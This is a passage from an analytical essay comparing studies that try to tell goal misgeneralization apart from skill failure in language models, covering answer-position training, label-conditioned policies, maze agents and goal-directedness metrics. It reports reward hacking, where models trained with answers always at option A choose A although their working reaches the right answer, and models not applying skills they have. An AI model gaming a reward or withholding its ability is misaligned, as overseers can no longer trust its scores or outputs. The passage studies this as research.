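The researchers list the model's skills as querying the user and doing arithmetic, and the test required little of either skill beyond what the examples showed. Expressions with three unknowns required one more question than any sample dialogue. But every variable had a value between −9 and 9, as in the examples, and the expressions with no unknowns were the easiest. The researchers also measured only how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer, so the evidence about its arithmetic comes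 from a few published dialogues. The three with no unknowns end in correct sums. In another, the model gave −4 instead of 2 as the value of 6 + u when u was −4.

There is stronger evidence that Gopher had the skill its intended goal requires than there is for the mouse trained with its cheese in the corner. Gopher could add 6 and 2, which was all the right response required. It may have failed to notice that 6 wasn't a variable, which would be closer to a fault of perception. Adding a few examples without unknowns to the prompt would have been an easy way to apply the quick-tuning definition. Gopher is now several generations old, so its mistake doesn't show what current models do.

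### Moving the right answer

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a much closer counterpart to the coin experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train small language models on 1,266 of them, with the right answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the right answer in a random position. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same questions with the options shuffled.

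The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on shuffled options got about 67% of the test questions right. The copies trained with the answer at A chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would get. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, also a larger model, fell from 82% to 31%.

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level has to clear the chasms on the way, but choosing A takes no skill, so a model that always did so might have lost its ability to do maths. The researchers therefore counted how often the working that a model wrote before its answer reached the right number while the model chose a wrong option. They compared the final number in the working with the correct answer, and separately used a second language model to judge whether the working supported the correct solution.

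The Qwen2.5-1.5B copies trained with the answer at A showed such a mismatch on 29% of all questions by the first check and 43% by the second. They got about 74% of questions wrong, so their working was right on between 39% and 58% of those. The questions they got wrong should be about as hard as the rest, because these copies chose A almost regardless of the question. We can compare these figures with the 67% of questions that the other copies answered correctly. The A-trained copies seem to have kept much of their skill but probably not all of it.

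The range is wide because the two checks give different results, with a large gap for Qwen2.5-3B (19% and 66%). The judge may overcount mismatches, since it flagged them on 11% of questions even for the 1.5B copies trained on shuffled options, where the number check found almost none.

Despite this uncertainty, the working shows whether the model could have achieved the intended goal on the very question where it chose A. An agent's path through a CoinRun level can't provide this kind of evidence. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this is another target-only shift, and the sceptic's objection applies to the maths as it did to the jumping.

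Mishra and colleagues also tried 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, on subjects such as biology and formal logic. The 1.5B copies trained with the answer at A chose it on 72–80% of these questions, against 24–32% for the other copies. This test changed the subject as well as the answer's position, and the habit of choosing A clearly carried over. But the researchers report the mismatch rates only for maths, so we don't know how much of the skill also carried over. A capability control for these models has to score their working. Putting every right answer at A wouldn't be enough, because a model that always chose A would score 100%.

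### Keeping the difficulty fixed

If a model does worse on new questions, they may simply be harder. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by using identical questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the same kind of question labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice.

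A loss of skill is a poor explanation for this drop, since the label doesn't make any question harder. However, the researchers built the failure in by hand, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Because they kept the questions the same, they also couldn't test whether the model's skill would carry over to unfamiliar ones. In one variation, they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, which were not equally difficult. Training on either set again made the model worse on the other.

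*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests that do vary difficulty. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on grids between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15, with six wall densities. The share of moves that were optimal fell as the grids became larger and the walls denser. The researchers also rotated and reflected the grids, which leaves the difficulty unchanged but would cause an agent that had learned to head for one corner to fail. This made no statistically significant difference.

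In separate mazes, the researchers included a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, and the agent reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This resembles the hoarding in Keys and Chests, although here nobody had trained the agent to value keys. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the key was more a distraction than a competing goal.

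The table shows what else changed in each test when the researchers changed the cue to the goal.

| Test | Change to the goal cue | Difficulty | Subject or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, no unknowns | Nothing left to ask | Easier | Same |
| Mishra and colleagues, maths | Right answer no longer always at A | About the same | Same |
| Mishra and colleagues, MMLU | Right answer no longer always at A | Not matched | Changed |
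| Barzdukas and colleagues, labels | Label in front of the question | Same | Same |
| Barzdukas and colleagues, two question sets | The kind of question | Not matched | Changed |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, useless key | Key no longer opens anything | Slightly easier | Same |

None of these tests made the task harder by a known amount while also changing the cue. The grid experiments made the two kinds of change only separately, so they lack the combined shift of the four-part design. Nearly all the models had 20 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by 2026 standards.

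### Estimating ability from parts of a task

Instead of changing the cue, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses the skills it has. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the score from acting at random, and R_able is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A model with weak skills can still score 1 if it does its best with them. The formula also supplies reference points that earlier definitions lacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but never say formally what counts as low reward.

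The difficulty is estimating R_able. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height.

1. They ask the model, as a separate task, to find the height of a single block, and record its errors.
2. A simulation takes the true heights from the tower task and adds errors drawn from that record.
3. The simulation picks the two blocks that then look tallest. The average true height of these towers is R_able.

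The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so with four blocks a random tower averages 15 cm and the best tower 17 cm. Suppose a model measures accurately enough to be able to average 16.6 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over a random tower when its skill allows 1.6 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Its average is 0.8 cm below the best possible, of which 0.4 cm is due to its limited skill and the rest to its not using the skill it has.

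The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks from three to five. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

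A long conversation can make a model perform worse, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation. The method assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like a lack of effort. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

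This is the most direct test so far of whether an agent has a skill that it isn't using. Nobody could have run it on the CoinRun agent, because that agent takes no instructions. But a low score doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead, and Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal stated in the prompt. They mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which could conflict with careful measuring.

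The method also does not test skill under unfamiliar conditions, because the subtasks use the same blocks as the full task. Researchers could rerun the subtasks with different blocks or noise to measure how well each skill holds up before they examine the model's goal.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sorted failures without measuring skill at all. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

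error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal and variance with behaviour that serves no goal.

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is B. We can write each choice as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error by squared distance from the right answer. A model that always chooses C has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that chooses at random has an average error of 1.5, of which 0.75 is bias and 0.75 is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so even random guessing has an error-incoherence of only 0.5. The paper's main results use a different measure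 of distance, but the researchers found the same pattern with this one.

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest. If wrong goals caused most failures on hard tasks, we would expect a model to fail in much the same way each time. The result suggests that failures of skill matter a good deal near the limit of what a model can do.

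But consistency is a poor test of whether a particular failure is one of skill or of goal. If Shah and colleagues' agent got stuck in the same place every time they turned its view upside down, its error would be almost entirely bias, even though its skill had failed. Similarly, a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it 30 times without pursuing any unusual goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs on average from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. Goal misgeneralization belongs in the first part, but so does any recurring failure of skill.

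In one of their experiments, the researchers trained networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, and the researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This seems to be the opposite of the usual conclusion from the CoinRun experiments, but the networks were doing the same kind of task as in training. The experiment therefore compares how quickly goals and skills are learned, while the dispute over CoinRun is about how well they generalize.

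### When nobody knows the training distribution

Langosco and colleagues had the code that generated their levels, so they could tell exactly which features of a test were new. For most language models, researchers have neither the training data nor a full description of it. If a model solves a problem that looks new, they can't tell whether its capabilities generalized out of distribution or its training data included a very similar problem.

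Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items worded differently from a test question but so similar that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger body of text used at the start. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. Developers normally filter out test questions by looking for matching text, but no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

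The researchers also trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves of MuSR but hardly changed on a related benchmark. That comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark. Still, the unseen half of MuSR resembles a set of held-out CoinRun levels, since both contain new examples of a familiar kind. The model's higher score on that half was not evidence of a broader skill.

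This is a particular problem for tests like Mishra and colleagues'. Training on 1,266 known questions taught the models to choose A, so moving the correct answer to another option is clearly a shift from that training. But most of the models' maths skill presumably came from earlier training on data that the researchers didn't control. The researchers therefore know that the goal cue was new but can't say how familiar the maths was.

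Comparing two sets of copies of one model avoids part of the problem. Both sets of Qwen2.5-1.5B copies had seen the same maths before the later training, so the difference between them must come from that training. Researchers could give both sets problems with more and more steps, place the right answer at A in half of them, and score the working separately from the choice. If the working got worse at the same rate in both sets, training with the answer at A would have changed what the model chose without making its skill decline faster. The test would show how quickly the skill declined as the problems got longer, but not whether the longest problems were outside the original training data.
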